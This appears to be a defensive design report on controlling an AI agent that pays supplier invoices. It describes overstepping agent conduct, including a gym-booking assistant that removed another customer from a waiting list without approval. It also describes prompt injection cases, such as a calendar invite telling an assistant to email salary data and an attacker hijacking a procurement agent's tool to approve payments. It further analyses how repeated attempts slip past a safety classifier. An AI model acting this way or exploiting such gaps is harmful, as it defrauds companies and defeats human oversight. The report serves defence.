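| Challenge | Stolen token | Impostor | Prompt injection | Overeager action | Honest mistake | Misaligned model | Compromised host | Assumption |
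|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh agent login | Stopped | Stopped | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | A thief or impostor lacks the agent's key |
| Approval, account hidden | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | The finance manager expects to pay this supplier |
| Approval, account shown | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | The agent can't use her phone, and she sometimes notices the change |
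| Approval after a call to the supplier | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | She uses a number from her own records, and her approval covers only this payment |
| Free-text reason | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Any caller can write a plausible reason |
| Checkable reason | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | The service ignores records that the agent or an outsider could have changed |
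| Grant limited by amount | Stopped | Stopped | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | The grant works only with the agent's key |
| Grant limited to known accounts | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | The signed grant contains the account numbers themselves |
| Runtime attestation | Stopped | Stopped | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Reduced | The hardware is sound, and the agent's key never leaves it |
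| Input label | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Reduced | Stopped | Stopped | Unaffected | Code outside the model sets and signs the labels, though some stored records lose them |

For this payment, the checkable reason and the list of known accounts seem to work as well as the phone call. But they also block payments when a payee has genuinely changed banks, so they are better used to choose which payments need a call.

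The table leaves out mistakes that involve a known account. If the agent confuses two suppliers with similar names, the list of known accounts won't stop the payment. Comparing the payment with the purchase order probably will, so the service needs both checks.

### A combined challenge

The service could run the checks in this order:

1. It checks the agent's token and key, and an attestation if the company requires one. If any of these fails, it refuses the payment and alerts the company.
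2. It applies fixed prohibitions, such as a ban on payments to an account the company has reported as fraudulent. These refusals are final too.
3. It compares the payment with the finance manager's signed grant, including the account, the amount and the running total.
4. It fetches the purchase order and the supplier's record from the systems that hold them, and checks that nobody has already paid the invoice.
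5. If everything matches, it pays. If the only thing missing is a fact that a person could find out, it holds the payment and asks her.
6. She finds out the fact, and her phone signs an answer that covers this exact payment.
7. The service repeats the first four steps with her answer in place of the missing fact, then pays from its own stored description.

The €4,800 invoice passes the first two steps. In step 3, the service finds that the account isn't on the list. In step 4, it finds an order for the right amount and a supplier record with the old account. The finance manager therefore only has to judge the change of account. Her phone can show the old and new account numbers, a note that the new one first appeared in an email today, and an instruction to call the supplier.

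Suppose the company pays 500 invoices a month and five of them have new account numbers (both figures are invented). Approving every payment at one minute each would take her more than eight hours. Calling about only those five, at ten minutes each, would take 50 minutes and stop more fraud.

Surapani and colleagues work through a similar sequence for a calendar assistant. A user asks the assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to email salary information to an outside address. Software outside the model refuses both the salary lookup and the email, because the user delegated only permission to read the calendar and the instruction came from untrusted text. The software doesn't need to recognise the text as an attack. The user then sees a readable record of the refusal and can confirm the refusal, approve the action once or narrow the action.

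Yan's study showed that letting people overturn a machine's refusal is risky, so the first two steps above refuse without human input, and step 5 requires a fact instead of an opinion.

Where the checks run also matters. Surapani and colleagues point out that software close to the model has access to the task and the documents the agent has read, but an agent may bypass that software when it calls the service. The service controls the money, but may receive only a valid token and an account number. In the combined design, the payment service makes every decision and uses the input label only to word the question. If the label is missing or false, the list of accounts still stops the payment.

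### When nobody answers

The finance manager may be asleep or on holiday when the question arrives. AWS warns that without a time limit, an agent can wait forever. AWS recommends passing the question to a second reviewer or a manager after a set time. If nobody responds, it recommends that the action normally be blocked.

A payment service can follow this advice with little disruption, because most invoices aren't due for weeks. It could give the finance manager one working day to respond and her deputy another, then refuse the payment and tell them both if neither has answered. It should never treat silence as approval, because a fraudster could then get an invoice paid by sending it just before a public holiday.

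The agent should carry on with other invoices while it waits. On one AWS service, an agent that stops responding to status checks while it waits for a reviewer loses its session after 15 minutes. The payment service should therefore store the pending payment itself, so that the reviewer's decision can still be applied if the agent's session has ended.

### How long an approval lasts

The finance manager can have a long time to answer, but her approval should expire soon after she gives it. The service can make the payment within seconds, so the approval could last only a few minutes and work only once. If the agent's limit changes or someone pays the invoice by hand in the meantime, the repeated checks in step 7 will stop the payment.

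Surapani and colleagues explain that an expiry time isn't enough on its own, because a task can end or change before its token expires. A call that was valid at the first step may be invalid by the fiftieth.

Adding the new account to the list of known accounts is a separate decision because it also affects later payments. The finance manager could make both decisions after one call, but the screen should offer them separately, with "this payment only" as the default. AWS accepts standing approvals for routine operations if each covers a specific action or resource and someone can revoke it. For riskier operations, it recommends either forbidding standing approvals or asking the reviewer to reconfirm them at regular intervals. A company could follow this by reviewing its list of known accounts once a year.

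### Who may answer for an organisation

The company's administrator should tell the payment service who may approve payments. Neither the agent nor anyone who writes to it should choose the approver.

The right to approve should belong to a role, so that a deputy can take over while the usual approver is on holiday and lose the right afterwards. The employee who ordered the goods shouldn't also confirm the bank details, because one dishonest person could then commit fraud alone.

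For large payments, the company could require two people to approve. If both look at the same forged letterhead, the second adds little. The check would be stronger if one called the supplier and the other compared the invoice with the order. AWS recommends recording who answered, when the question reached them and when they replied. The company could also use these times to spot careless approvals, such as a reply within four seconds, which is too little time to call the supplier.

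### What a sub-agent may satisfy

A main agent may give the invoice to a helper, which then receives the challenge. In Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol agents use to pass each other tasks, a helper that lacks the authority for a step marks its task as waiting for authorization, as AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains. The agent that assigned the task can then pause its own task in the same way, and so on up the chain until the request reaches a person.

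The protocol doesn't define what the resulting approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. The company and the payment service have to settle this themselves. A reasonable rule is that an agent may satisfy a challenge only with authority or evidence it already has:

- The helper may prove that it holds its own key and name a purchase order for the service to fetch.
- The main agent may give the helper permission to pay another known account, if its own grant covers that account.
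- Neither may approve the new account, because the finance manager never gave the main agent authority over it.

The payment service's question should reach the person approving the payment word for word, however many agents pass it on. The approval should name the payment, so that no other agent can use it for something else.

Anthropic checks a task when one agent hands it to another, and checks again when the second agent returns its results. This later check reviews everything the second agent did, in case something it read misdirected it, but can only attach a warning to the results. A warning may be enough for draft code, but it would come too late for a payment, so the service has to check each payment before it goes out.

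### After a refusal

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a limit on how long Claude Code can keep trying after refusals. Automatic mode pauses after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the action, automatic mode resumes. Any allowed action resets the consecutive count, but the total count continues through the session until it causes a pause. Users can't change either limit.

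If nobody is there to ask, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. When Anthropic first described the rule in March 2026, the software ended the run instead. The new behaviour suits a long coding job, where a few false alarms shouldn't waste a night's work. But the rule no longer limits how many times an unattended agent can try.

Even three tries may be too many for payments. The classifier misses 17% of overeager actions, so if its verdicts were independent, at least one of three dangerous attempts would get through 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a classifier that blocks one attempt is likely to block a similar one.

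The payment service should therefore attach its refusal to the invoice and the account, not to the agent's session. The refusal would then apply no matter which agent asked, which tool it used or how it split the amount. The agent could name one more supporting record, report the problem to the finance manager and continue with other invoices. If the service refused payments to several unknown accounts on the same day, it could suspend the agent's right to pay but let the agent keep preparing payments for a person to send.

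The finance manager also can't rely on an instruction she types to the agent, such as "don't pay new accounts". Claude Code's classifier enforces such instructions, but it finds them by rereading the conversation each time, so it can lose one when the software shortens a long conversation. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a fixed rule, which the software applies before the classifier evaluates the action.

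### Published designs and official guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, agrees with the combined design on two important points. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, decide when an action needs human approval. An uncertain agent should stop and refer the problem to a person by default.

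The agencies also recommend that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person approve high-stakes actions as well. Approval from several agents may add little if they all see the same evidence. A second agent would be more useful if it could consult the supplier's record while the first saw only the email.

The guidance recommends attesting the agent's code and requiring fresh cryptographic proofs before every privileged action. Both help against thieves and impostors, but the table shows why they can't replace a check on the account. For example, in one of the agencies' own scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments with the agent's authority, and the logs look legitimate. A signed list of accounts would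 stop payments to the attacker, but the company would need a separate restriction on changes to contracts.

Surapani and colleagues sort actions by risk. An agent can carry out low-risk reads with a narrow token, the service checks medium-risk actions, and the principal approves each high-risk action, including every payment. AWS also puts financial transactions in its strictest group, but lets each company decide whether to require one reviewer, several reviewers or a separate channel.

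The combined design uses fewer approval prompts because it treats the finance manager's signed grant as advance approval for payments that match it. This is a reasonable tradeoff if she keeps the list of accounts accurate. If she doesn't, approving each payment might catch some errors, but evidence on how people respond to frequent prompts suggests it wouldn't catch many.

AWS says that reviewers need to see the agent's chain of reasoning, and treats showing only the proposed action as a common mistake. But Kodathala and colleagues found no sign in their tests that the agent's explanation helps an approver who already has the facts. A company could keep the reasoning for investigators and show the finance manager the account's history instead.

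### Reducing the need to ask

Every question takes time, and the delay matters more in work that depends on quick, repeated actions. According to Anthropic, business customers who use automatic mode complete about 25% more code changes than those who don't. The teams that chose it may have been more productive anyway, so the questions probably explain only part of the difference.

Asking users fewer questions doesn't necessarily lead to more harm. Anthropic also examined coding sessions that its safety system had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. Because all of these sessions had been flagged, the percentages don't give the rate of harm in ordinary work. Users also chose their own settings, so the comparison doesn't prove that automatic mode caused the difference.

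Narrower permissions make many questions unnecessary. An agent that can pay only known accounts never needs a prompt about a new one, because it leaves that invoice for a person. In the earlier example, the agent loses autonomy over only about five invoices a month. Removing its right to edit supplier records restricts the agent even less, since it doesn't need that right to pay an invoice.

A sandbox suits work that can stay inside it. The invoice agent could read emails, extract the amounts and prepare a payment file there without asking anyone. But a payment has to leave the sandbox to have any effect. Anthropic found sandboxes safe but laborious to maintain, because each new capability needs its own configuration and network access weakens the isolation. Surapani and colleagues note that a sandbox can stop an agent from deleting files but can't check whether the user authorised an email.

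Making actions reversible lowers the loss from a mistake. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that booked gym classes in Australia for its user. It reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the agent couldn't undo it. If the booking system had held the removal as a pending change for an hour, the gym could have cancelled it.

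Payments can have a similar delay. If the bank holds each payment for a day and the company discovers 90% of fraudulent ones in that time (an invented figure), the expected loss from a fraudulent €4,800 payment falls to €480. If blocking a genuine payment costs €20, the fraud risk above which blocking is cheaper than allowing rises from about 0.4% to 4%, so the company could let more payments through without a question. The delay helps only if something during it could reveal the fraud, such as the finance manager's call or a message to the supplier's old contact address.
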